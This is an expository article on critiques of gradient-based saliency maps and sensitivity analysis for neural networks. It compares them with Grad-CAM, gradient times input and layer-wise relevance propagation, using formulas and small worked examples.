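# Critiques of gradient-based saliency maps and sensitivity analysis for neural networks

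## What does a gradient saliency map compute?

A gradient saliency map is a heatmap of an input to a neural network, most often a photograph. Each pixel's colour shows how strongly a small change to that pixel would affect the network's output. Anyone with a copy of the network can make a map with one extra pass through the network, and people often read the map as an explanation of the network's decision. Researchers have argued in many papers that this reading is wrong, and much of the argument is about what exactly the colours represent.

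### Classifiers, scores and gradients

An image classifier assigns an image a label from a fixed list. Nearly all the classifiers in this literature are deep neural networks, stacks of layers made of small units. Each unit takes numbers from the layer below, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and applies a simple function to the sum. The usual function is the rectified linear unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(z,0)$, which keeps positive sums and sets negative ones to zero. Most networks for images are convolutional, a design that *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) describes in detail. A convolutional layer slides a set of learned filters across the image, and each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that records where the filter's pattern appears.

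The top layer of the network outputs one number per class, called the class score or logit. A final step, the softmax, exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their total, which gives probabilities that sum to one. A class's probability can therefore rise because its own score went up or because the scores of other classes went down.

If one pixel value increases slightly while the rest of the image stays the same, the class score changes, and the ratio of the score change to the pixel change is approximately the partial derivative of the score with respect to that pixel. If the derivative is 0.5, increasing the pixel value by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.005. The input gradient is the list of these derivatives, one per input value, at a given image. Backpropagation computes them all in a single backward pass, starting at the class score and multiplying by each layer's derivatives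 on the way back to the input. Training uses the same procedure to compute derivatives with respect to the weights, whereas a saliency map keeps the weights fixed and uses derivatives with respect to the image.

### The founding proposals

The idea is older than deep learning. *NeuralSens* (2020) traces the use of partial derivatives on neural networks to the mid-1990s, when researchers evaluated them over a whole dataset and argued that they could expose irrelevant variables. That gives one verdict per variable for the entire model. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, wanted a verdict for each single case (the journal version followed in 2010). For a classifier with two classes, let $p(x)$ be the probability it gives to the positive class. Their "explanation vector" for a data point $x_0$ is the local gradient of that probability:

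$$\eta_p(x_0)=\nabla p(x)\big|_{x=x_0}$$

The sign of each entry shows whether raising that feature slightly would raise or lower the probability, and the size shows by how much. The vector points in the direction in which the probability increases fastest.

Baehrens and colleagues tried this on small images of handwritten digits, with a classifier that separated twos from eights. The classifier didn't output probabilities they could differentiate, so they fitted a second one that imitated it and disagreed with it on only 2% of the test digits. Starting from a two, they moved the image step by step along its explanation vector. In the clearest cases, the strokes that an eight has and a two lacks began to appear. It didn't always work, and some eights never turned into twos. They concluded that the vectors show how to edit a digit so that its label changes, and that this gives a better understanding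 of why the classifier decided as it did. Later critics challenged the second claim.

Their other main experiment suits the method better, because a drug chemist wants to know what to alter in a given compound, and a gradient is a sensible guide to that. A model used counts of 142 molecular substructures to predict whether a compound causes mutations. When they ranked the substructures by average gradient over 4,512 test compounds, nine of the ten known to cause mutations came out near the top, and the five known to counteract them had a mean rank of 138. Epoxides, a group of reactive substructures, generally make a compound mutagenic, but chemists had known since the 1980s that this doesn't apply to steroids, and the epoxide gradients for steroids were close to zero. However, Baehrens and colleagues acknowledged that the gradient is zero where the probability is flat or at its peak.

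Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, brought the idea to large image classifiers. Their argument starts from a model simple enough to read directly. Suppose the score of class $c$ for an image $I$, written as one long list of pixel values, were linear:

$$S_c(I)=w_c^{T}I+b_c$$

Then, they wrote, the size of each weight in $w_c$ defines the importance of the corresponding pixel. A deep network's score is nothing like linear. But near any particular image $I_0$ a linear function approximates it, in what mathematicians call a first-order Taylor expansion:

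$$S_c(I)\approx w^{T}I+b,\qquad w=\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\bigg|_{I_0}$$

The weights of this linear approximation are the input gradient at $I_0$. A colour pixel has three values (red, green and blue) and so three derivatives, and Simonyan and colleagues gave the pixel the largest absolute value among the three. They differentiated the class score rather than the softmax probability. In the same paper, they also used gradients to generate an image typical of a class, and there they explained that they used the score because the probability can be raised merely by lowering the scores of other classes.

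They also expected the pixels with the largest derivatives to correspond to the object's location, because these pixels need to change least to affect the score most. They gave no derivation for this expectation, but they tested it in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge by growing the brightest parts of each map into a region of similar colour and drawing a box around it. The boxes had an error rate of 46.4% with five guesses allowed per image. The winning entry had 29.9%, but it had also learned from data that marked where objects were, while the saliency network had seen only class labels. The maps therefore carry information about where objects are, but this test doesn't show whether they locate the evidence, meaning the parts of the image that led the network to its output.

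### Variants

Sensitivity analysis is the general name for scoring each input value by the size of its partial derivative. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, give a common version with the square:

$$R_i(x)=\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right)^{2}$$

Here $f$ is the output to explain and $R_i$ is the score of input value $i$. Squaring the gradient gives the map more contrast than taking its absolute value, but ranks the input values in the same order. Both discard the sign, so the map doesn't show whether increasing an input value would raise or lower $f$.

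Gradient times input keeps each derivative's sign and multiplies the derivative by the input value, $x_i\cdot\partial S_c/\partial x_i$. In *Not Just a Black Box*, Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) noted that this product approximates, to first order, the effect on the output of setting the input to zero. Multiplying by the input also makes the maps crisper. According to Montavon and colleagues, a feature counts under this method if it is present in the data and the model reacts to it.

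Multiplying the gradient by the input can reverse the ranking of two features. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a linear model that predicts an investor's capital in ten years as $C=1.05\,x_1+10\,x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the amounts placed in two investments. The gradient is 1.05 for the first and 10 for the second, so an extra dollar adds more to the predicted capital if it goes into the second. But if the investor has put \$100,000 into the first and \$1,000 into the second, gradient times input attributes \$105,000 of the predicted \$115,000 to the first and only \$10,000 to the second.

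Zeiler and Fergus used deconvolution to see which patterns in an image excite a given unit deep in the network. They kept one activation, set the others in its layer to zero, and sent the signal back through reversed versions of each layer to the pixels. Simonyan and colleagues then showed that this computation is the same as backpropagation except in how it treats the ReLU. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues combined the two treatments in *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) to produce guided backpropagation.

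The table compares the rules. Here $z$ is the ReLU's input on the forward pass, and $r$ is the signal reaching it from the layer above on the backward pass. The last three columns show the signal each rule passes to the layer below in three made-up cases.

| Method | Passes $r$ down only if | $z=2,\ r=0.4$ | $z=-1,\ r=1.1$ | $z=2,\ r=-0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | $z>0$ | 0.4 | 0 | −0.5 |
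| Deconvolution | $r>0$ | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | $z>0$ and $r>0$ | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

According to *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016), the plain gradient relies on information from the lower layers and the image, while deconvolution relies on information from the layers above. Guided backpropagation filters signals using both, and so blocks every negative one. Springenberg and colleagues got noticeably cleaner pictures with it, but acknowledged that neither it nor deconvolution computes a true gradient. Later tests found guided backpropagation insensitive to what the network had learned.

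Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, stops the backward pass early, usually at the last convolutional layer. That layer holds a stack of feature maps $A^k$. For each one, Grad-CAM averages the derivatives of the class score $y^c$ over all $Z$ positions in the grid, which gives a single weight for the whole feature map:

$$\alpha_k^c=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

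It then adds up the feature maps with these weights and sets negative totals to zero:

$$L^c=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha_k^cA^k\Big)$$

Grad-CAM's map is coarse, but it depends visibly on the class. In the networks Selvaraju and colleagues used, it is a grid of 14 by 14 cells, which software then enlarges to fit the photograph. For a picture of a cat and a dog, guided backpropagation gave nearly identical maps for both animals, while Grad-CAM's map moved from one animal to the other when the class changed. Grad-CAM takes derivatives with respect to feature maps rather than the input, but it is still a gradient-based method because it computes its weights from those derivatives.

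### Faithfulness and plausibility

With so many methods available, users have to decide which maps to believe. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two standards that earlier work had often conflated. Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model relied on, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to a person. An explanation can have either one without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg consider plausible but unfaithful explanations potentially the worst kind, for instance when a judge uses a program that predicts reoffending and assumes its explanation shows what the prediction was based on.

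They also explain why it doesn't help to measure whether people work better with an explanation. Imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights, and their performance would improve, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

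Saliency maps normally can't be checked against a correct map, because none exists. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people can't supply one, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge the explanation wouldn't need it. Outlines that people draw around the object can't serve as the correct map either, because they record what a person would rely on, and a network may rely on something else, especially when it gets the answer wrong. For example, a map that covers a dog perfectly is unfaithful if the network relied on the grass. By this standard, the localisation challenge of 2013 measured something closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

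When a saliency map looks odd, it is hard to tell whether the fault lies in the model or in the method used to explain it, as Ancona and colleagues point out. *Saliency Maps*, a chapter in an online textbook on interpretable machine learning, gives a good example. A standard network labels a photograph of a dog beside a book "greyhound", with a probability of 35%. The plain gradient highlights the dog and some areas around the book. Grad-CAM highlights only the book, which the chapter dismisses as senseless. That judgment assumes the network based its label on the dog. The chapter itself later concedes, "We do not have a ground truth for the explanations."

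Researchers therefore use indirect tests. Selvaraju and colleagues covered patches of an image one at a time, recorded how much the class score changed, and checked whether Grad-CAM ranked the patches in a similar order. Over 2,510 images, the rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation, where 1 is perfect agreement. They concluded that Grad-CAM was the more faithful of the two. They may be right, but 0.254 is weak agreement, and Ancona and colleagues show that the size of the patches changes which regions seem to matter.

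Jacovi and Goldberg expect that no method will meet a strict standard of faithfulness, and would rather ask how faithful a method is for a given model and kind of input. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a thesis from November 2026, still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because researchers can measure it only through proxies, whose results vary across tasks and models.

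### Use in 2025 and 2026

Despite this, the maps are still in use. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) call feature attribution one of the dominant interfaces between complex models and the people who use them. An attribution is the score a method gives an input feature for its share in a prediction. The term covers much more than gradients, but several of the methods they survey use gradients, including Grad-CAM and integrated gradients. Integrated gradients adds up input gradients along a path from a reference input, such as a black image, to the real one, and theorists were still publishing new characterisations of it in 2025. GradientSHAP repeats that calculation for many reference inputs drawn from the data and averages the results.

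## Why does sensitivity not show which evidence produced a prediction?

The most basic objection to sensitivity maps is that they measure the wrong quantity. A Berlin group including Wojciech Samek, Grégoire Montavon and Klaus-Robert Müller developed this objection in a series of papers between 2015 and 2017. They argued that derivatives describe how the class score would vary if the input changed, while people who ask for an explanation usually want to know where the score came from. Müller had also co-written the 2009 paper in which Baehrens and colleagues proposed gradients as explanations. By 2015 the group had a rival method, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the class score backwards through the network and divides it among the inputs.

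### Variation and value

To find out what the squared derivatives of sensitivity analysis divide up, Montavon and colleagues added them together:

$$\sum_i R_i(x)=\sum_i\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right)^{2}=\|\nabla f(x)\|^{2}$$

The total is the squared length of the gradient, and the length of the gradient measures how steeply $f$ rises at $x$ in its steepest direction. So a pixel with 3% of the total accounts for 3% of the squared steepness at that image, not 3% of the class score, which isn't part of the sum. Montavon and colleagues concluded that sensitivity analysis explains a change in the function's value rather than the value itself.

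A class score can change while its derivatives stay the same. If we add 100 to the class score of every possible image, every score changes, but the derivatives and the saliency maps do not. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015), which introduced LRP, made the general point that a function's value at a point has no direct relationship to its derivative there.

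Bach and colleagues also objected to the direction in which gradients point. They considered a classifier that reports an object whenever $f(x)>0$ and is most uncertain at $f(x)=0$. On their account, explaining a positive score means comparing the image with a nearby one on that boundary. But the gradient points towards a local maximum of the score, so for an image the classifier already labels a car, it leads to an even more car-like image. Following the negative gradient may not help either, because the direction of steepest descent can miss the nearest part of the boundary by a wide margin.

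Papers usually sum up the argument in two questions about a car. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) gave an early version in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, where they distinguished evidence that a car is present from changes that would make the image belong more or less to the category. Montavon and colleagues shortened this to "what makes this image more/less a car?" and "what makes this image a car?", and argued that sensitivity analysis addresses only the first. Arras, Horn and colleagues (2017), in *What is relevant in a text document?*, added "at all" to the end of the second question and called local steepness a relatively weak proxy for the function value.

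Samek and colleagues noted that the gradient can jump when a small change to the image switches a ReLU on or off. They therefore expected gradients to reflect mostly local details that make a given car look more or less like a car, and few of the features that make up the car as a whole.

### An absent feature with a large derivative

*Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) compares the approaches on a linear model, where the difference is clearest. If the score is $f(x)=\sum_p x_pw_p$, one natural way to divide it is to give each input value its own term, $x_pw_p$. Sensitivity analysis gives it $w_p^2$, which doesn't contain $x_p$. A linear model's sensitivity map is therefore the same for every input.

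A crude hypothetical car detector counts the wheels ($x_1$) and licence plates ($x_2$) in a photograph and computes $f=x_1+5x_2$. In one photograph it finds four wheels and no plate, so the score is 4.

| Feature | Value | Derivative | Share of sensitivity | Part of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheels ($x_1$) | 4 | 1 | 1/26 (4%) | 4 |
| Licence plates ($x_2$) | 0 | 5 | 25/26 (96%) | 0 |

The plate gets 96% of the sensitivity although the photograph doesn't contain one, while the wheels, which supplied the entire score, get 4%. Using absolute values instead of squares only lowers the plate's share to five sixths. The ranking is correct as a guide to raising the score, since a plate would add five points and another wheel only one, but it is wrong as an account of where the score of 4 came from.

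The example depends on zero meaning absence. Samek and colleagues stated in 2016 that their argument applies if $x_p$ measures how far a feature is present. That is true of counts, and it fairly describes many units deep inside a network, where an activation of zero means that the unit didn't detect its pattern. It fits pixels much less well, because a pixel value of zero usually means black, and a black pixel can be part of a tyre. The product $x_pw_p$ is then zero even if the network relied on the tyre being dark.

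### The rooster behind the flowers

In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Samek, Wiegand and Müller (2017) discuss a photograph that a network correctly labels "rooster". Yellow flowers hide part of the bird, and they identify the red comb and wattle as the basis for the network's decision. A heatmap from sensitivity analysis indicates which pixels to change to make the image look more or less like a rooster to the network. They argue that in this picture those pixels would be the flowers. Changing them in the right way would restore the hidden parts of the bird, which would probably raise the class score. The map may therefore mark the flowers, which are no sign of a rooster, and leave out the pixels that were pivotal for the prediction.

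Samek and colleagues argued that the change "most probably" would increase the score, but they did not report the derivatives at the flower pixels or the score of an edited picture.

The argument also skips a step, because the derivatives at the flowers may well be large, but this doesn't follow from the fact that a picture with more rooster in it would score higher. Painting the rest of a rooster over the flowers means changing many pixels by large amounts in a coordinated way. A derivative describes a minute change to one pixel while the others stay fixed. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, includes both restrictions in its definition of a saliency map, which covers only "infinitesimal independent per-pixel perturbations".

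Some published maps look the way the argument predicts. In a scooter picture from the 2016 paper, sensitivity analysis gives large scores to parts of an empty street. Samek and colleagues say that putting motorbike-like structures there would increase the class score, and they later explained the flowers in much the same way. In the 2017 paper, a picture of a volcano has large scores in the sky. But the explanation for these maps has the same gap as the rooster argument. Gradient maps are also generally noisy, and noise alone would put bright pixels in an empty street.

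The view that the street and the flowers aren't evidence is also only a person's judgment. Samek and colleagues themselves warned in their 2015 paper that context can be very important for classification. A network could learn that scooters are often photographed on streets, or that roosters turn up in gardens, and use this to classify them. To find out whether the flowers are evidence for this network, someone would have to alter them and see how the score changes, which is roughly what removal tests do.

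The rooster example is not typical of saliency maps. *SmoothGrad* (2017), a paper about reducing noise in these maps, reports that in practice the map for a label does seem to correlate with the regions where the labelled object is, although the match with what a person would pick out is "rough at best".

### Words that count against the prediction

An input usually contains some features that support the predicted class and others that count against it. Sensitivity analysis also fails to distinguish between them, because it squares the gradients or takes their absolute values.

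Samek, Wiegand and Müller showed this with a network that sorts newsgroup posts into twenty topics. In their example, the network assigned a post to the medical topic. Both sensitivity analysis and LRP highlighted words such as "sickness", "body" and "discomfort", which fit that topic. The post also contained "ride", "astronaut" and "Shuttle", which suggest that it is about space. LRP gave these words negative scores, so its heatmap showed them in blue and the supporting words in red. Sensitivity analysis couldn't separate evidence for the medical topic from evidence against it, so a reader of its map might conclude that "astronaut" supported the classification.

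*Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP* (Arras, Horn and colleagues, 2016) sets out the arithmetic that causes this for this kind of network. The network receives each word as a list of 300 numbers. To score a word, sensitivity analysis takes the derivative of the class score with respect to each number, squares the derivatives and adds them up. The result can't be negative, so a word that lowers the medical score and a word that raises it both come out positive.

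Arras and colleagues also tested whether negative scores carry information. They took posts that the network had misclassified and scored every word for the correct topic. Then they deleted words in order, lowest score first, by setting each word's 300 numbers to zero. Under LRP the lowest scores are negative, and deleting those words led the network to classify more of the posts correctly. Under sensitivity analysis the lowest scores are close to zero, and deleting those words affected the results less than deleting words at random. So the words with negative LRP scores had counted against the correct topic, and sensitivity analysis offered no way to find them.

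The sign of a derivative can differ from the sign of a contribution, so keeping the signs instead of squaring the derivatives, as the explanation vectors of 2009 did, still doesn't show which inputs supported the prediction. Suppose a linear model gives a weight of −2 to one of a word's 300 numbers, and that number is −3. The derivative is −2, so raising the number would lower the score, but its term in the score is $(-3)\times(-2)=+6$, which supports the class. Samek and colleagues made the equivalent point about images in 2015. For each pixel, the gradient gives a direction in colour space in which the score rises, but it doesn't directly indicate whether the region contains evidence for or against the prediction. Multiplying the derivative by the input value recovers the right sign in a linear model, which is one reason to prefer gradient times input to the plain gradient here.

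### A correct answer to a different question

The Berlin group objects to calling salient pixels the reasons for a decision, not to the derivatives themselves. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) still describes saliency much as Simonyan and colleagues did in 2013, as a way to find which pixels to modify to affect the class score most, and the objection doesn't apply to that description.

Some users want to know what to change. Drug chemists like those Baehrens and colleagues had in mind, for example, can use a warning that adding a particular substructure would make a compound dangerous. But a doctor may want to know why a program flagged a particular scan, and a sensitivity map could mislead them by marking healthy tissue where a lesion would raise the score.

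The harm done by the wrong reading depends partly on how often the two questions have the same answer. Arras and colleagues provided some data on this for text in their 2017 paper, which compared the top-ranked words under sensitivity analysis and LRP for 1,165 newsgroup posts about space, medicine and computer graphics. They used a convolutional network and a linear model based on word frequencies.

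| Words compared | Same words, convolutional network | Same words, linear model |
|---|---|---|
| Top word | 81.9% | 50.9% |
| Top two | 42.6% | 23.1% |
| Top three | 15.8% | 7.3% |
| Top four | 4.0% | 1.6% |

Both methods usually pick the same word as the most important in a post, at least for the convolutional network, but their rankings diverge quickly after that. Arras and colleagues saw no qualitative difference between the methods when they listed the twenty highest-scoring words for a topic across the whole test set. The choice of method therefore matters more for explaining one prediction than for describing a class.

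The linear model is the more instructive case because both methods reduce to simple formulas. Sensitivity analysis ranks words by $w_i^2$, while LRP ranks them by $w_ix_i$ plus an equal share of the model's constant term. Sensitivity analysis therefore ignores how often a word occurs and whether it supports the topic, which is enough to change the top word in about half of the posts. These figures measure agreement, so they can't be used to judge which method is right. They may also understate the problem, because the comparison covers only words that occur in a post, and the licence plate example depends on a feature that doesn't occur.

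### "What makes this a car?" compared with what?

The critics prefer to ask how much each feature contributed to a prediction, but there is no fact about this without a reference state. In the car detector example, the photograph has four wheels, no plate and a score of 4. If the reference is an empty photograph, which scores 0, the wheels account for all 4 points. If the reference is a photograph with four wheels and a plate, which scores 9, the missing plate accounts for the whole 5-point difference, and the wheels account for none of it because both photographs have them. Both answers are correct, and they differ because the references differ.

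The Berlin group knew that they needed a reference, and Bach and colleagues made it part of their definition. They wanted each pixel's contribution relative to the state of maximal uncertainty, $f(x)=0$. If the classifier gives a probability for a yes-or-no question, they subtract 0.5 so that zero again marks the point of indecision. One way to use such a reference is a Taylor expansion around an image $\tilde{x}$ for which $f(\tilde{x})=0$:

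$$f(x)\approx\sum_i\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigg|_{x=\tilde{x}}(x_i-\tilde{x}_i)$$

Each term multiplies a derivative, taken at a reference image, by the difference between the actual input value and the reference value. Sensitivity analysis leaves out that difference and takes the derivative at the actual image $x$. The reference is an image with a score of zero, and there are normally many of these. Bach and colleagues recommended one close to $x$, or an average over several, and called the choice a free parameter.

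Zero is also a doubtful reference for the networks that most people want to explain. A network that chooses among a thousand classes learns only to give the correct class the highest score. Samek and colleagues acknowledged this in 2015 and expected such a network to be most uncertain at some positive score. They thought this put LRP at a slight disadvantage in their experiments. The softmax makes the problem worse, because adding 100 to every class score leaves all the probabilities unchanged. A car score of 4 and a car score of 104 can therefore belong to identical predictions. An explanation that divides up the score has to attribute the extra 100 to something, although it made no difference to the decision. Gradients ignore the value of the score, as the same shift showed earlier, but that value can be partly arbitrary.

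Even with a fixed reference, a score can be divided among the features in many ways. Bach and colleagues showed this with a counterexample to their own approach. If a linear model's score of 4 is the sum of two terms, 6 and −2, the obvious division assigns 6 to one feature and −2 to the other. Another rule divides the 4 in proportion to the size of each term, ignoring signs, and assigns 3 and 1. Both divisions satisfy completeness because they add up to the score, but the second presents a feature that lowered the score as support for the class. Bach and colleagues therefore stated that adding up to the score does not make a decomposition unique or guarantee that it is meaningful, and LRP needs further rules to choose one.

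The critics treat missing features differently in different examples. With the rooster and the scooter, they consider it an error to mark a place where something is missing. But in the 2015 paper, they count the missing stroke on the left side of a handwritten 3 as strong evidence that it is a 3 and not some other digit. Baehrens and colleagues had read one of their explanation vectors in the same way, saying that the classifier called a digit a two and not an eight because certain lines were lacking. These cases are compatible if each involves a different comparison. A gap in the ink matters if the alternative is an 8, but not if it is a blank page. So a bright patch over an empty region isn't always a mistake. It may correctly show why the classifier chose one class over another, although a sensitivity map doesn't indicate which alternative is being compared.

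What remains of the objection is narrower than "gradients can't explain predictions", but it is still damaging for sensitivity maps. In one family of networks, gradients divide up the score exactly. Montavon and colleagues consider ReLU networks without biases, the constants that units normally add to their weighted sums. Multiplying every pixel of the input by some positive number $t$ multiplies the score of such a network by $t$ as well, and it follows that

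$$f(x)=\sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

The reference here is the same image faded almost to black. The derivatives are the same ones a plain saliency map uses, but each is multiplied by its input value. In most practical networks, however, there are biases, so the products generally don't add up to the score, and the derivative at the image can differ greatly from the derivatives along the path from the reference to the image.

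## Does layer-wise relevance propagation find the evidence that gradients miss?

Bach and colleagues designed LRP to explain the class score itself rather than how it varies. LRP divides the score among the units one layer down, then divides each unit's share in the same way, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels. The resulting maps often look better than sensitivity maps. Samek and colleagues found that LRP marked the shape of the mountain in the volcano photograph where sensitivity analysis had marked the sky, and that it marked the rounded outline of a coffee cup in another photograph. They called the LRP maps "subjectively better", which is a judgment of plausibility, but LRP also beat sensitivity analysis in their removal tests. Whether the maps are faithful depends on how LRP divides the score, which it can do in many ways.

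### Rules for dividing the score

In LRP, a unit's share of the score is its relevance. If unit $k$ has relevance $R_k$ and passes the amount $R_{j\leftarrow k}$ to unit $j$ in the layer below, the amounts it passes on must add up to what it had:

$$\sum_j R_{j\leftarrow k}=R_k$$

The relevance of unit $j$ is the sum of everything it receives from above. If every layer follows this rule, the total relevance is the same at every layer, and the relevance of the pixels adds up to $f(x)$. Montavon and colleagues compare this to electric current, which divides at each junction without loss. Conservation also makes the scores easy to group. For example, the relevance inside a box around an object adds up to the share of the score that LRP assigns to the object, and the remainder is the background's share.

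The basic rule divides a unit's relevance in proportion to what each lower unit contributed to its weighted sum. With $a_j$ for the activation of unit $j$ and $w_{jk}$ for the weight between $j$ and $k$,

$$R_j=\sum_k\frac{a_jw_{jk}}{\sum_{j'}a_{j'}w_{j'k}}\,R_k$$

Dividing by the sum of the contributions becomes unstable when they nearly cancel. If they are 100 and −99, they add up to 1, so the rule passes 100 times the unit's relevance to one input and −99 times to the other. The epsilon rule adds a small number $\epsilon$, with the same sign as the sum, to the denominator. This keeps the fraction from becoming too large but loses a little relevance.

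The alpha-beta rule treats positive and negative contributions separately:

$$R_j=\sum_k\left(\alpha\,\frac{(a_jw_{jk})^+}{\sum_{j'}(a_{j'}w_{j'k})^+}-\beta\,\frac{(a_jw_{jk})^-}{\sum_{j'}(a_{j'}w_{j'k})^-}\right)R_k,\qquad \alpha-\beta=1,\ \ \beta\ge 0$$

The superscripts select only the positive or only the negative contributions. Some papers put a plus sign before $\beta$ and require $\alpha+\beta=1$, so their $\beta=-1$ is the same setting as $\beta=1$ in papers that use a minus sign. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0$, a unit passes relevance only to inputs with positive contributions.

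### Two explanations of the same output

A network with two inputs and two hidden units is enough to show that the choice of rule matters. It has no biases, and it computes

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\qquad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2),\qquad f=h_1+h_2$$

For the input $(2,1)$, the hidden units have values 1 and 3 and the output is 4. Both rules give $h_1$ a relevance of 1 and $h_2$ a relevance of 3, and they differ only in the next step.

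| Relevance passed down | Basic rule, to $x_1$ | Basic rule, to $x_2$ | $\alpha=1,\beta=0$, to $x_1$ | $\alpha=1,\beta=0$, to $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From $h_1$ | 2 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| From $h_2$ | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

The unit $h_1$ receives 2 from $x_1$ and −1 from $x_2$. The basic rule passes relevance back in those amounts, while the other rule drops the −1 and assigns all of the unit's relevance to $x_1$. The derivatives of $f$ at this input are 2 and 0, so gradient times input also gives $(4,0)$.

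Both explanations add up to 4, so conservation doesn't determine which one is right, and neither does switching inputs off. The network outputs 4 with $x_1$ alone, 1 with $x_2$ alone, and 4 with both. If we start from zeros and switch on $x_1$ first, $x_1$ adds 4 and $x_2$ adds nothing. If we switch on $x_2$ first, $x_2$ adds 1 and $x_1$ adds 3. Here each rule happens to match one of the two orders, and neither order is the correct one.

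Settings with $\beta$ above zero can also make a neuron pass on more relevance than it has. No input lowered $h_2$, so with $\alpha=2$ and $\beta=1$ it would pass on 6 units of relevance instead of 3, unless the software makes an exception for such cases.

### Deep Taylor decomposition

Montavon and colleagues offered a theoretical justification, called deep Taylor decomposition, for the rule with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0$. A Taylor expansion of the entire network needs a reference image, and a good one is hard to find, so they expand one hidden unit at a time.

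They assume that a unit's relevance equals its activation times a positive constant, $R_k=a_kc_k$. This makes the relevance a ReLU function of the layer below, which they can expand around a nearby "root point" where it is zero. Each input to the unit gets the derivative at the root point multiplied by the difference between its actual value and its value there. If the unit's bias is zero or negative, and the search for the root point reduces only the inputs that raised the unit's activation, these terms are exactly the shares under $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0$. They then repeat the procedure one layer down.

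In the small network, $h_1$ falls to zero when $x_1$ drops from 2 to 1 and $x_2$ stays at 1, so its root point is $(1,1)$. The root point of $h_2$ is $(0,0)$. The explanation $(3,1)$ therefore combines comparisons with two different reference inputs. A large network has as many references as active units.

Other ways of searching for the root point give other rules. The rule for pixels uses the lowest and highest values a pixel can have. This partly solves the problem of the black tyre, where the product of weight and pixel value is always zero, because the rule gives a black pixel relevance if a brighter one would have lowered the unit's activation.

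The theory depends on the factor $c_k$ being constant, and Montavon and colleagues argue only that it is approximately constant. In *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Sixt and Landgraf (2022) objected that this isn't enough. A ReLU network is linear only within small regions of its input space, and a first-order expansion is exact only if the root point lies in the same region as the input. Sixt and Landgraf proved that going layer by layer can't enlarge the region where the root point may lie. They also computed the root points for 1,000 random inputs to a three-layer network with random weights, and every rule they tried placed some of them outside the region. Although the network was tiny and untrained, these failures show that the rules don't guarantee a valid root point in general.

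Sixt and Landgraf also showed that if the root points stay fixed when the input changes slightly, the theory's whole construction reduces to the gradient multiplied by the difference between the input and a root point. If the root points move with the input, their movement adds a term to the relevance, and the theory restricts that term so little that it can produce any map. They concluded, "A theory under which anything can be justified is clearly insufficient." This removes the main theoretical reason to trust LRP's maps, though it doesn't prove that the maps are wrong.

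### The equivalence with gradient times input

In the small network, the basic rule and gradient times input agreed, and this was no coincidence. Write each unit's relevance as $R_k=a_kc_k$ again, but without assuming that $c_k$ is constant. An active ReLU unit without a bias outputs exactly its weighted sum, so $a_k$ cancels the denominator of the basic rule and leaves

$$R_j=a_j\sum_{k\ \text{active}}w_{jk}c_k$$

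Backpropagation computes the sum on the right. At the output $c=1$, so at the inputs each $c_i$ is the derivative $\partial f/\partial x_i$ and each relevance is $x_i\cdot\partial f/\partial x_i$.

Ancona and colleagues credit this result to 2016 papers by Shrikumar and colleagues and by Kindermans and colleagues, and they generalised it. They proved that, for any activation function, the epsilon rule is equivalent to gradient times input with the slope of each activation function replaced by the ratio of its output to its input. For a ReLU, the slope and the ratio are equal. A sigmoid outputs 0.5 when its input is zero, so the ratio becomes very large near zero. In their experiments with sigmoid networks, the epsilon rule put most of the attribution on a few features and gave no meaningful map.

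Sensitivity analysis still falls short because it leaves out the input value, but the equivalence means that much of LRP's advantage may come from multiplying the gradient by that value. Montavon and colleagues mention that the work on text classification used the epsilon rule, so in a ReLU network the negative scores for words such as "astronaut" are roughly what gradient times input would have given. The epsilon rule is also open to an objection that applies even to linear models, where some weights serve only to cancel noise in the data.

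LRP's developers reply that they recommend other rules for images. Montavon and colleagues argue that nearly identical inputs should have nearly identical explanations, and illustrate this with a small ReLU network that computes $\max(x_1,x_2)$. At $(3,2.9)$, gradient times input gives $(3,0)$. At $(2.9,3)$ it gives $(0,3)$, although the input and the output have hardly changed. The LRP rule with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0$ gives $(1.55,1.45)$ and then $(1.45,1.55)$. They saw the same contrast when they moved a handwritten 2 across the image and tracked the relevance in each quadrant.

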